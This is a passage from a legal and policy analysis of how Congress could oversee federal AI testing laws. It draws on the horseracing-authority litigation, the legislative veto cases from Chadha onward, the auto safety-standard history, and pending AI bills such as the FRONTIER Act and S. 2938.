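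The Fifth Circuit's argument is strongest on lawsuits, because the Act gives the FTC no part in the Authority's decision to seek an injunction. Its argument about fines is weaker, because the FTC can consider a contested penalty afresh, even if its review comes late and many people settle first.

The Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's ruling on 28 October 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. In June 2025 it set aside the decisions of the appeals courts and told the courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit unanimously upheld the Act again in December 2025, finding that the Authority "lacks the final say" over both rulemaking and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit again struck down the enforcement powers on 11 June 2026.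 The Eighth Circuit, which had sided with the Sixth, had not ruled again by July.

The Fifth Circuit has put its latest ruling on hold, so the Act still applies in most racing states. FBT Gibbons reports that separate litigation has blocked enforcement in some places, including Louisiana and West Virginia. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the U.S. Supreme Court for review on 15 May 2026, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) shows that its lawyers certified its response on 28 August, the last known step in the case. Even if the Court took the case this autumn, it would be unlikely to rule before 2027.

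Meanwhile, other challenges continue. In April 2026, a federal court in Kentucky found the Authority's fee formula arbitrary. In October, a Florida trainer argued that the Authority had denied him a jury trial and exceeded its powers (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*).

### How far the comparison carries to AI

IVOs would have much less power than the Authority. They could demand access to a developer's records, staff and systems, but couldn't impose a fine or go to court. If a developer refused access, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to sue. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary would decide whether to restrict the model. The Fifth Circuit's objection to private enforcement would therefore apply to little of what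 IVOs do.

Its 2022 objection to private rulemaking is more relevant. The Under Secretary would approve an IVO's methods at the start and could revoke its licence later, but the bill does not expressly allow the Under Secretary to rewrite a particular benchmark. The power to set minimum requirements for all assessments might be an adequate substitute. A court would have less reason to doubt the arrangement if the Under Secretary also had to approve important changes to an IVO's methods before the IVO used them.

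A self-regulatory organisation for AI, in which developers helped to write and enforce rules for their whole industry, would be closer to the horseracing model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that government authorise and supervise private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Voluntary membership would carry less constitutional risk than compulsory membership, though the legal protection would put pressure on developers to join.

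The main proposals from AI companies in June 2026 kept a larger role for government and wouldn't give an industry body the final decision. Khan reports that OpenAI wanted mandatory government evaluations before release, alongside the private audits, but the evaluator wouldn't be able to block a release. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

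If Congress created an AI self-regulatory organisation, the SEC's powers over FINRA would be a safer model than the FTC's over the Authority. The SEC can itself investigate and sue, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw its regulatory role. Members of Congress could then hold an agency responsible for a bad test, but they might still have trouble reviewing the test itself. The FTC approves the Authority's rules by order, and it is unclear whether Congress could disapprove such an order under the fast track. When the FTC rewrites one of those rules, it has to use ordinary rulemaking, and Congress can disapprove the resulting rule.

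### Voluntary commitments

The White House accord of September 2026 is not backed by a rule or licence from a supervising agency. Under its deadlines, the companies that signed are to hire an outside auditor a month before their standards for internal controls must be ready. If each company writes its own standards, a good audit result will show only that the company followed them.

Congress can't disapprove the accord or a developer's safety framework, because neither is an agency rule. A committee can still request the auditor's contract, the standards and the findings, and subpoena them if a company refuses. A company that falsely tells the public it has completed an audit may also face a claim that it deceived customers or investors, even if the audit was voluntary. Such a claim wouldn't help with a weak framework that the company described honestly.

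To set a stronger standard, Congress has to replace the promise with a statutory duty. The FRONTIER Act would do this in part by making large developers' safety frameworks binding on them, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer could still change its framework, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change. This is close to incorporating a private standard "as amended", except that the company bound by the standard also writes the amendments. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would be the main limit on those changes. If Congress disapproved the requirements because they were too weak, developers would have more freedom until the Under Secretary issued new ones.

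## Checking a review power against the United States Constitution

Congress could try to keep control of AI tests by writing a legislative veto into the law that authorises them. One chamber, both chambers or a committee could then cancel a test without passing a new law. Congress used such vetoes for about 50 years, until the Supreme Court ruled against them in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

### INS v. Chadha

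Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. The law let the Attorney General suspend a deportation that would cause extreme hardship, and an immigration judge suspended Chadha's under this law. The law also required a report to Congress on each suspension and let either chamber reverse the suspension by resolution. On 16 December 1975, three days before its deadline, the House reversed six of the 340 suspensions before it, including Chadha's. Members had no printed copy of the resolution when they voted, and neither the Senate nor the President took part.

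The Court held that the House's vote was unconstitutional. Under its test, an action by Congress is legislative if it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress. Both chambers must pass such an action and present it to the President, who can sign or veto it. The Constitution lists a few exceptions, such as the House's power to impeach and the Senate's power to approve treaties, but reversing an official's decision isn't one of them.

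A House resolution cancelling a cyberattack test would fail for the same reason, because it would release developers from a duty and stop the agency from enforcing it. The House could still pass a resolution criticising the test, since that would not change anyone's legal position.

Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He thought the House had acted like a court by judging six people without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. His reasoning would have left open whether Congress could veto general rules. It would still count against a veto over the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because each order would restrict a particular developer's model.

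Justice Byron White dissented. He counted nearly 200 statutes with legislative vetoes and argued that without them, Congress would have to either try to write laws detailed enough to cover every situation or leave major policy to unelected officials.

White also pointed out that agencies already make binding rules without a vote in Congress, so he saw no reason to forbid Congress from keeping a check on them. A veto only blocks a change an agency has proposed. He argued that if neither chamber objects, the House, the Senate and the executive have all accepted the change. The majority replied that an agency must stay within the statute that gives it power, and that courts can enforce this limit. No similar limit applies to a chamber's reasons for using a veto.

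The majority's reply is less reassuring when the statute is vague, because a court would have little to enforce under a criterion as loose as the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk. But White was too pessimistic about the alternatives, since Congress now has the Congressional Review Act. The drawback of *Chadha* is that the President gets a say, so the new Democratic majorities won't be able to cancel a weak AI rule on their own in 2027 if President Trump objects.

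### Extending the ruling to agency rules

*Chadha* concerned decisions about individuals, but 13 days later the Supreme Court applied the result to agency rules in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council* (1983). It affirmed two appeals court decisions without full argument or a majority opinion, so the reasoning appears only in those decisions and in White's dissent. Both appeals court decisions had been unanimous, according to the Congressional Research Service.

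One case concerned a 1978 law on natural-gas prices, which Congress had passed after months of deadlock. Under the law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission would try a new pricing system on a small group of industrial customers. The commission could then propose extending it, but either chamber could veto the extension. White thought this veto had made the compromise possible, because members could see how the experiment went before committing to a larger programme. A legislator might want the same arrangement for an AI test that began with three developers.

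The other case concerned the FTC. A 1980 law let the two chambers of Congress jointly veto the commission's rules. In 1982 the Senate voted 69 to 27, and the House 286 to 133, to veto a rule requiring used-car dealers to tell buyers about known defects. After the Court's decision, the veto had no legal force. The FTC still left the known-defects requirement out of the rule it issued in 1984, so the vote may have influenced the commission.

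Under the two decisions, a veto is unconstitutional if the President has no part in it, even when both chambers approve it. This also applies to vetoes of independent agencies' rules. White found that especially hard to accept, because the President had no day-to-day control over those rules to lose to a veto.

### Officers and boards that answer to Congress

Congress might try to control a test through someone it trusts instead of voting on the test itself. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits this approach. The case concerned a 1985 law that set yearly targets for reducing the federal deficit. If the government was going to miss a target, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, decided how much to cut from each programme, and the President had to order exactly those cuts.

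Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. It had never done so, but the Court thought an officer would be inclined to obey whoever could dismiss him. The Court held that Congress can't give the job of carrying out a law to an officer it can remove by any means other than impeachment. Working out the cuts counted as carrying out the law because the Comptroller General had to interpret the statute and use his judgement.

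The FRONTIER Act's yearly GAO report on the verification market is permissible under this ruling because GAO would only provide information. Congress couldn't let the Comptroller General license IVOs or decide what cyberattack score counts as too dangerous.

In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the constitutionality of a board of legislators. Congress had agreed to lease Washington's National and Dulles airports to a regional authority, but some members feared that the authority would move flights from National to the more distant Dulles. Congress therefore required the authority to set up a review board of nine members of Congress, who could veto its budget, regulations and master plan. After the Justice Department warned that earlier versions of the board would be unconstitutional, Congress specified that the nine would serve "in their individual capacities" as representatives of airport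 users.

The Court didn't accept this label, partly because the law required nearly all of the members to sit on relevant congressional committees but didn't require them to use the airports. It didn't decide whether the board's veto was executive or legislative, because the veto was unlawful either way. Members of Congress can't exercise executive power, and nine of them can't legislate for both chambers.

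The case also shows that a veto power can be challenged in court before anyone uses it. The board had voted not to block the authority's master plan, but people living under the flight paths sued. The Court let the suit proceed because the threat of a veto had undoubtedly influenced the plan.

Suppose Congress created an AI Test Board of eight senators and representatives with security clearances, and no federal cyberattack test could take effect until the board approved it. Its members could examine classified tasks that most of Congress couldn't see, but the board would be unconstitutional for the same reasons as the airports board. Under *Bowsher*, appointing outside experts instead wouldn't solve the problem if congressional leaders could dismiss them.

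Limiting the board to delaying decisions might not be enough either. In the *Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991*, Congress changed the airports board's membership and replaced its veto with the power to make recommendations and delay decisions. The D.C. Circuit struck down the new board as well in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994). An AI board could lawfully read the tests, question officials and publish its advice, as long as the agency was free to ignore it.

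### Powers that remain lawful

Congress can disapprove a test by joint resolution, because both chambers vote and the President can sign or veto the result. It can also require that a test be approved by joint resolution before it takes effect. Either chamber can then block the test by not voting, which has much the same effect as a one-chamber veto, as Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, noted in 1984. The legal difference is that the agency's test is only a proposal until Congress acts, so a chamber that does nothing hasn't changed anyone's rights.

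Requiring a legislature to approve each decision can create a lot of work. In 1948 Congress required both chambers to approve every suspension of deportation. A year later, according to Justice White's dissent in INS v. Chadha, the House Judiciary Committee called the system "not workable". Requiring a vote on every quarterly revision of an AI test could cause the same problem.

*Chadha* also left Congress free to require notice and a waiting period. The Court compared the deportation law without its veto to a "report and wait" system it had approved in 1941, which sent new rules of court procedure to Congress before they took effect. Congress can use such a period to pass a law blocking a test before the test becomes binding on developers.

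Congress can also use a sunset clause to limit how long an agency's authority lasts, a method of control the Court specifically mentioned. It can refuse to fund a test, since the Constitution requires a law before the Treasury can pay out money. But it can't provide the money and let a committee decide later whether the agency may spend it.

### Why committee vetoes survive

Presidents objected to committee vetoes even when they accepted vetoes by a full chamber, and courts would probably not enforce one after *Chadha*. Congress has still kept writing them. Louis Fisher, a longtime specialist on the subject at the Congressional Research Service, counted more than 400 new legislative vetoes between *Chadha* and 2005. Most required an agency to get a committee's approval, often before moving money from one purpose to another.

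Agencies comply with clauses requiring committee approval because they want flexibility in spending and have to return to the same committees for money every year. In 1984 President Reagan said he would treat such clauses in a spending law as having no legal effect. The House Appropriations Committee then threatened to take away NASA's freedom to exceed its spending caps, along with the committee's power to approve the increases. NASA's administrator offered a compromise in which the agency promised not to exceed the caps without the committees' approval, so the committees kept their control without a clause that anyone could challenge in court.

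The office that runs federal AI tests could easily make a similar promise. If it wanted to move $5 million from cyberattack tests to biological-weapons tests halfway through the year, asking two committees would be quicker than waiting for a new spending law, and nobody outside the government would have much reason to sue. The arrangement would be less stable if a committee used it to decide what a binding test required. A developer whose costs rose as a result could challenge the committee's role, and the agency could no longer treat the arrangement as a private understanding.

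### What happens to the agency's power

If a court strikes down a veto clause, it must decide whether the agency keeps the power the veto was meant to check. This is a question of severability, meaning whether the rest of a law can stand without the invalid part. The leading case on the severability of legislative vetoes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987).

When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it gave employees who lost their jobs a first right to be hired by other airlines. The Secretary of Labor could issue regulations for the programme, but either chamber of Congress could veto them. Fourteen airlines argued that because the veto was invalid, the hiring duties were invalid too. The Supreme Court asked whether Congress would have passed the programme without the veto, and whether the remaining law would still work as Congress intended. It unanimously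 upheld the programme without the veto. The statute described the hiring duties in enough detail that they hardly depended on the Secretary's regulations, and members of Congress had paid little attention to the veto in debate.

The agency therefore kept its power, but Congress lost its veto over how the agency used it. This matters beyond airlines because Congress had attached hundreds of vetoes to grants of authority, as *Severability, Checks & Balances, and Executive Power* notes in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Challengers also have the harder task in these cases. According to a Justice Department brief, a trial court upheld the President's power in a dispute over federal pay plans because the challengers hadn't shown that Congress would have withheld that power if it couldn't have kept a veto.

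When a legislative veto is unconstitutional, the power it was attached to is sometimes invalid too. In *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), the appeals court in Washington considered a 1974 law that let the President delay spending unless either chamber objected. The court concluded that Congress would never have granted this power without the veto, because it had passed the law to stop Presidents from holding back money.

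If Congress added a one-chamber veto to the FRONTIER Act and a court struck down the veto, the duties the bill itself imposes on developers would almost certainly survive. The Under Secretary's power to write licensing rules would probably survive too. It is harder to predict whether a court would preserve a power to require "any test the official considers necessary" if the law had made that power subject to a veto, because members might have accepted something so open-ended only on the condition that they could cancel the results.

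Congress can specify in the law what happens if a court strikes down the review power. The deficit law in *Bowsher* included a fallback procedure in case a court rejected the Comptroller General's role, and the U.S. Supreme Court let that procedure take effect. The airports law instead provided that if a court struck down the review board, the authority could no longer take any decision the board could have vetoed, including adopting a budget. Such a clause prevents an agency from using its powers without the review Congress required, but in an AI law it could leave the country without new tests until Congress acted again.

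### Seat belts and air bags

Congress overturned one technical standard for car safety by statute and then declined to veto another. In the early 1970s most Americans didn't wear seat belts, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wanted cars to have passive restraints (air bags or automatic belts), which protect people without their having to do anything. In 1972 an appeals court suspended that requirement because the agency hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for repeatable results.

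For 1974 models, manufacturers could instead fit an ignition interlock, and most did. It stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device, which could respond to a dog or a bag of groceries as if it were an unbelted passenger.

In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to ban mandatory interlocks, and the Senate supported a ban the following month by 64 to 21. President Ford signed the resulting law in October. It barred the agency from requiring interlocks, or even accepting them as a way to meet a standard, and it limited seat-belt warning buzzers to eight seconds. It also gave Congress 60 days to cancel any future standard requiring passive restraints by a resolution of both chambers, without the President's signature.

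The agency did so in June 1977, under President Carter, with a standard that would start with large cars in the 1982 model year and cover all new cars by 1984. Opponents introduced a resolution to veto it. On 12 October the Senate voted 65 to 31 to set the resolution aside, and the full House never voted, so the standard stood. One likely reason for the different result is that the interlock had already annoyed millions of drivers, whereas the new restraints were four years away.

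The standard survived the veto attempt, but in October 1981, under President Reagan, the agency repealed it before any car had to comply. Insurers sued, and on 24 June 1983, the day after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the agency hadn't adequately explained the repeal. But the Court rejected the argument that Congress's earlier acceptance of the standard made the repeal more suspect. It said that even clear approval by Congress, unless written into a statute, wouldn't show whether the agency could later change its mind.

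In 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new standard to phase in passive restraints from the 1987 model year unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. The states didn't pass enough qualifying laws, so the phase-in went ahead. In 1991 Congress required air bags by statute, in the same law that rewrote the rules for the airports board.

The interlock ban lasted much longer than the 1977 standard because Congress had put it in a statute. Congress relaxed the ban in 2012, and the agency can now accept an interlock as a way to meet a standard but still can't require one. So even if supporters of an AI test defeat a resolution against it, a later administration will probably be able to repeal the test. Opponents who ban a method by statute may keep it out of use for decades, even if the technology improves.

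### Four sample clauses

The clauses below are invented. The verdicts follow from the cases above, assuming that the tests bind developers or that the agency spends public money to run them.

| Clause in an AI law | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No test takes effect until a joint resolution approving it becomes law." | Valid | Both chambers and the President take part, and the test binds nobody before then |
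| "A test ceases to have effect if either chamber passes a resolution against it within 60 days." | Invalid | One chamber would change developers' duties without the other or the President |
| "The agency may not spend money on a new type of test without the written approval of both Appropriations Committees." | Invalid | A committee would control how the agency carries out the law, although the agency might comply anyway |
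| "If both chambers pass a resolution objecting to a test, the agency must reconsider it and publish its reasons within 60 days. The resolution does not go to the President." | Doubtful | The test stays in force, but Congress would give the agency a new duty without the President |

A defender of the last clause could call it a reporting requirement, which *Chadha* allows. A challenger could answer that an ordinary reporting requirement comes from a statute the President has already had the chance to veto, while this duty would arise only when the two chambers voted. The airports board had a similar power to make the authority consider and vote on a matter, but the U.S. Supreme Court didn't decide whether that power would have been lawful on its own. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the agency to reconsider every test and publish its reasons on a fixed date, whether or not the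 chambers object.

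## Writing a review power into a new AI law

A review power can be constitutional and still achieve nothing, for example if the deadline for using it passes while Congress is in recess. Anyone drafting an AI testing law has to decide which decisions to delegate, who can change the law's scope and in which direction, what happens if the legislature does nothing, how long it has to act, and when the scheme ends. Congress hasn't enacted such a law for frontier models, but its members have proposed different answers to these questions in bills and drafts.

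### Five federal proposals

On 29 September 2025, Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which contains an approval requirement. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone who develops a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from February 2026.

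The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, relies on expiry dates. The American AI Security Act of November 2026 instead sets deadlines for the government's own reviews.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for temporary waivers from federal regulations that obstruct an AI product.

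| Proposal | Who can change what it covers | If Congress does nothing | Main time limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The Energy Secretary proposes a new definition and Congress must approve it | The 10²⁶ definition stays | First recommendations to Congress within 360 days, then yearly updates | Programme ends after 7 years unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them | An increase takes effect | At least 180 days between publishing an increase and applying it | None |
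| Great American AI Act draft | Congress alone, with yearly advice from CAISI | The definitions stay until the main duties lapse | First advice by 1 January 2028 | 3 years unless renewed |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department writes the regulations for covered models | Reviews go ahead, but a late review doesn't stop a release | 30 days for a review, with a possible 30 more | None reported |
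| SANDBOX Act | The White House office grants waivers | Each waiver stands | Two years for a waiver, with renewals | Each waiver expires unless renewed |

### Which decisions to delegate

S. 2938 would reserve almost every decision for Congress except the design of the tests, which the Energy Department would settle without a congressional vote. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its tests would have to be at least as demanding as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) expected in the real world. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request or face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

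Under the bill, a developer must take part in the programme to release a model, but release doesn't depend on the result. A developer could still release a model that succeeded at every cyberattack task. The department would report the risks to the developer and recommend licensing or other controls to Congress, with nationalisation among the options it would have to consider. This is a reasonable division of work if members don't yet know what result should stop a release, but a dangerous result has no legal consequence until Congress passes another law.

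The Great American AI Act draft would delegate more of the policy by letting the Commerce Secretary write regulations on the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" that large developers use to assess catastrophic risk. The draft defines covered models and developers in the statute, so the Secretary could decide how strict the tests are but not which models and developers they cover.

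Delegating "technical details" without also delegating policy is hard, as the MT-7 example showed. To address this, a law could require the agency to run each new version of a test on a fixed set of older models. The agency could adopt the new version at once if every model got the same verdict as before, but would have to tell Congress and wait if any verdict changed. This wouldn't catch every change, because a new version might treat future models differently, but it would let evaluators replace leaked tasks without a long procedure.

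### Who can change the scope, and in which direction

The FRONTIER Act's rule that the computing threshold can only be raised conflicts with the bill's own criteria. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If those advances made smaller training runs dangerous, meeting the criteria would require a lower computing threshold, which the Under Secretary has no power to set. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them.

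One good reason to allow increases is that 10²⁶ operations may become normal for ordinary products as companies train larger models. A law that covers hundreds of harmless models wastes the time of developers and officials. Supporters of a one-way power can also argue that an official shouldn't extend regulation to new companies without a vote. Under a one-way power, a small developer can plan a training run without worrying that the threshold will drop before it finishes.

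This argument is weaker for the FRONTIER Act than for a law that relies on computing power alone. The bill's most expensive duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If the Under Secretary could lower the computing threshold, newly covered small developers would mainly have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. The change would affect big companies more, because their safety frameworks have to cover only frontier models. A big company can currently leave an efficient model out of its framework if training took just under 10²⁶ operations, even if the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

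S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary propose a higher or lower threshold, or a definition that doesn't use computing power, but no change would take effect until Congress approved it by joint resolution. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the head of CAISI would recommend updates to the definitions each year, but Congress would have to amend the statute to adopt them.

A law could also define covered models by what they can do. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Commerce Department designate models that meet capability thresholds, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department could then add a new model that needs little computing power without going back to Congress. But someone has to test a model to know whether the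 law applies to it, whereas a developer can estimate computing power before training starts. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a short screening test for models above a low computing threshold and applying the full duties based on the result.

### A threshold example

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ training operations today to be able to break into a practice computer network, and better algorithms divide that requirement by a constant factor *r* each year. After *t* years, a model with the same ability needs 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ operations. The table uses two assumed values of *r*. The lower value is close to the research group Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models, which has a wide margin of error.

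| Years from now | Operations needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Operations needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

After one year at the slower rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ wouldn't cover it. After two years, the interval between reviews under the FRONTIER Act, an equally capable model would need a ninth of the original computing power at the slower rate, or a thirty-sixth at the faster rate. The seven-year figures are relevant to S. 2938, whose programme would last that long, but they aren't a reliable forecast because progress is unlikely to stay constant for seven years.

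The bills differ in how an agency could respond to the model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department could designate it. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a lower threshold and wait for Congress to act. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the head of CAISI could recommend a lower threshold in the next yearly report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could not bring it within the definition.

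The gap in the FRONTIER Act extends to its emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce can issue only against frontier models. As an exception, an order restricting a frontier model also covers later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. This clause is sensible because developers often train smaller models on a larger model's outputs, but it helps only after the Secretary has issued an order against the larger model. The bill's definition of a frontier model has no similar clause.

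A falling requirement doesn't prove that the threshold should fall at the same rate. Network defences may improve, so an attack that works today may fail in two years. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. A drafter therefore has to decide whether the law targets a fixed level of danger or the leading models. The FRONTIER Act's criteria are based on danger, but its one-way power suits a law that targets the leading models.

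If the law is meant to address danger, it would work better to let the agency propose changes in either direction, with a different check on each. The agency could lower the threshold by regulation, within a limit set in the statute, and Congress could disapprove the change under the fast track. An increase would need Congress's approval. Increases need the stricter check because a threshold that is too low means some unnecessary paperwork for companies until someone corrects it, while one that is too high could allow a developer to release a dangerous model, which nobody can recall once its weights are public.

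### What happens if the legislature does nothing

Under an approval requirement, a proposal fails if Congress does not act. S. 2938 says a proposed definition "shall not go into effect" until a joint resolution approving it becomes law. The bill sets no date for a vote and no special procedure, so opponents could filibuster the resolution, and a proposal that most members supported could fail without a vote. In the next Congress, Democrats would need four Republican votes and President Trump's signature to lower the definition's threshold.

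A drafter who wants Congress to make the decision should add a fast track. The law could have party leaders introduce the resolution automatically, take it away from a committee that hasn't acted within a set number of days, ban amendments, limit debate and require a vote by a fixed date. This would usually force members to vote on the resolution instead of letting it expire in committee, though it can't guarantee a vote because each chamber can change its own rules.

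The FRONTIER Act has the opposite default from S. 2938. If Congress did nothing, an increase would take effect and the law would cover fewer developers, whereas under S. 2938 the definition would stay the same. Either default can be defended, but members should know which one they are voting for.

Drafters also have to specify what happens if the agency doesn't respond in time. Under the American AI Security Act, developers would give the NSA information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, and the agency would examine whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, MeriTalk reported. If a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the initial 30-day review would end on 31 March, or on 30 April if extended. If the NSA needed until 10 May, the developer could release the model before the agency had finished.

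This default gives the government a reason to hire enough evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason to submit a model late in a busy month or to supply documents slowly. The law should start the clock only when the submission is complete, and provide a quick way to decide whether it is. It could also allow a partial release after a missed deadline, for example to a limited number of customers who have agreed to monitoring. That would limit both the developer's losses and the harm the model could do while the review continued.

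The SANDBOX Act has a similar default for agencies. If the agency responsible for a regulation didn't respond to a waiver request in time, the White House office would assume the agency had no objection. Congress would receive reports on the waivers but wouldn't vote on each one. A company could therefore get a waiver from a testing rule that Congress had examined and left in force, without another decision by Congress. A new AI law could prevent this by stating that no other statute allows an official to waive its testing duties, though a later Congress could override that provision.

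### Requiring approval for every major rule

The Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act would extend the approval requirement to every major federal rule. The House has passed versions of it several times since 2011, including in June 2023, but none has become law. Members introduced it again in both chambers in 2025.

Under recent versions, a major rule would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it within 70 session days. The President could put a major rule into force for 90 days in an emergency or for a few other reasons, including national security. Smaller rules would still take effect unless Congress disapproved them.

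Supporters of the REINS Act argue that rules with large costs are effectively laws, so elected members should vote on them. Under the Congressional Review Act, members can complain about an unpopular rule without voting on it, and a President can protect the rule with a veto. The REINS Act would require Congress to approve such a rule before it takes effect, so neither avoiding a vote nor a veto would keep it in force. Supporters also expect agencies to consult members earlier and write more moderate rules if they know they will need a majority. If both parties voted for an AI testing rule, companies could be less likely to delay compliance in the hope of repeal.

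The main argument against the REINS Act is that many rules would fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. Agencies submitted about 115 major rules a year under President Biden, by GAO's count. Recent versions of the bill allow up to two hours of Senate debate on each resolution, so debating 115 could take 230 hours. Congress would probably approve routine rules in batches, with little of the scrutiny that supporters want. Either chamber could block a contested rule by doing nothing, which would give opponents an advantage even when the original law ordered the agency to act.

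Congressional approval wouldn't make a rule as secure as a statute. The REINS Act would preserve legal challenges to approved rules and wouldn't expand the agency's authority, so a court could still strike down a test that Congress had approved. But an agency might also need Congress's approval to repeal a major test, so a bad test could stay in force because Congress hadn't approved its repeal.

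The opponents have the stronger case on AI tests, which evaluators need to revise every few months. Putting the test tasks in smaller rules that don't need approval would avoid some votes, but Congress would then approve only a general duty, and the agency would control the tasks that define it. A narrow approval requirement like the one in S. 2938 is easier to justify because it applies to a single decision about scope, which Congress would probably face only every few years.

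### How long the legislature has

A waiting period works only if it is longer than the procedure Congress would use to stop the measure. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days would normally allow time for a fast-track disapproval, but may not if the lookback provision applies. Under the 2025 calendar, a threshold increase published on 28 August could have taken effect on 24 February 2026, about three months before the Senate's fast track ended in late May. Developers released from the law in February could have been covered again in May if Congress had disapproved the increase.

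The waiting period could instead end when the last fast-track period does. This would be more predictable for developers, though it would delay some increases by several months. The drafter should also specify whether the law counts calendar days or days of session. A period of thirty calendar days that starts in late July may include hardly any days when Congress can vote, while thirty days of session may take months.

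Evaluators also need enough time. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that an early version of the June 2026 executive order would have given the government up to 90 days of access to some frontier models, and that the final order reduced this to 30. That scheme is voluntary, so an unfinished evaluation only leaves the government knowing less about a model. The American AI Security Act, however, allows a release if the deadline is missed, so the length of the review period directly affects safety.

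The Great American AI Act draft could require large developers to hire a licensed IVO before any existed. Developers would have a year from enactment to hire one. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to set up CAISI under the new law and another three months to appoint its director. The director would then have to write the licensing rules and approve some IVOs, with no deadline for either. If the director took office after five months, only seven would remain for the rules, the applications and the contracts. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by tying the duty to hire an IVO to licensing.

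The AI Incident Reporting Act would require some information to reach Congress much sooner. A developer would have seven days to report dangerous activity. For the most serious reports, such as one with evidence that a model could improve itself without human help, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs. Two days is too short for Congress to pass anything, but members could question officials before the model spread further.

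### When the scheme ends

A sunset reverses the default for an entire law, because supporters have to win another vote to keep it. Members who doubt that a test works may accept it for a few years but not permanently, and the expiry date gives Congress a reason to look at the results. However, the law can lapse because of a dispute about something else. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, expired at the end of September 2025 although members of both parties wanted to keep it. A spending law revived it in November, but only for a few months. The Great American AI Act draft would reauthorise it.

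The draft's three-year term would leave little time to learn anything. If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, large developers would have had until 1 January 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and hire an IVO. The first yearly report recommending changes to the law would have been due the same day, before there was much to report. The third would have been due on 1 January 2030, the day the duties expired. Congress would effectively have had only the second report, due in January 2029, to work from, and a year to act on it.

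S. 2938 would give Congress more evidence. The Energy Department's first plan would be due 360 days after enactment, followed by yearly updates until the programme ended after seven years. However, the ban on releasing a model without taking part in the programme has no expiry date. A court would probably decide that nobody can break a duty to join a programme that no longer exists, but the bill could avoid the argument by ending the ban and the programme together.

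The Great American AI Act draft has separate sunsets for different parts. The developers' transparency duties, the IVO system and the displacement of state laws would each end after three years unless Congress renewed them. CAISI's legal basis and the Commerce Secretary's power to write transparency regulations would end at the same time. The draft's whistleblower protections have no expiry date.

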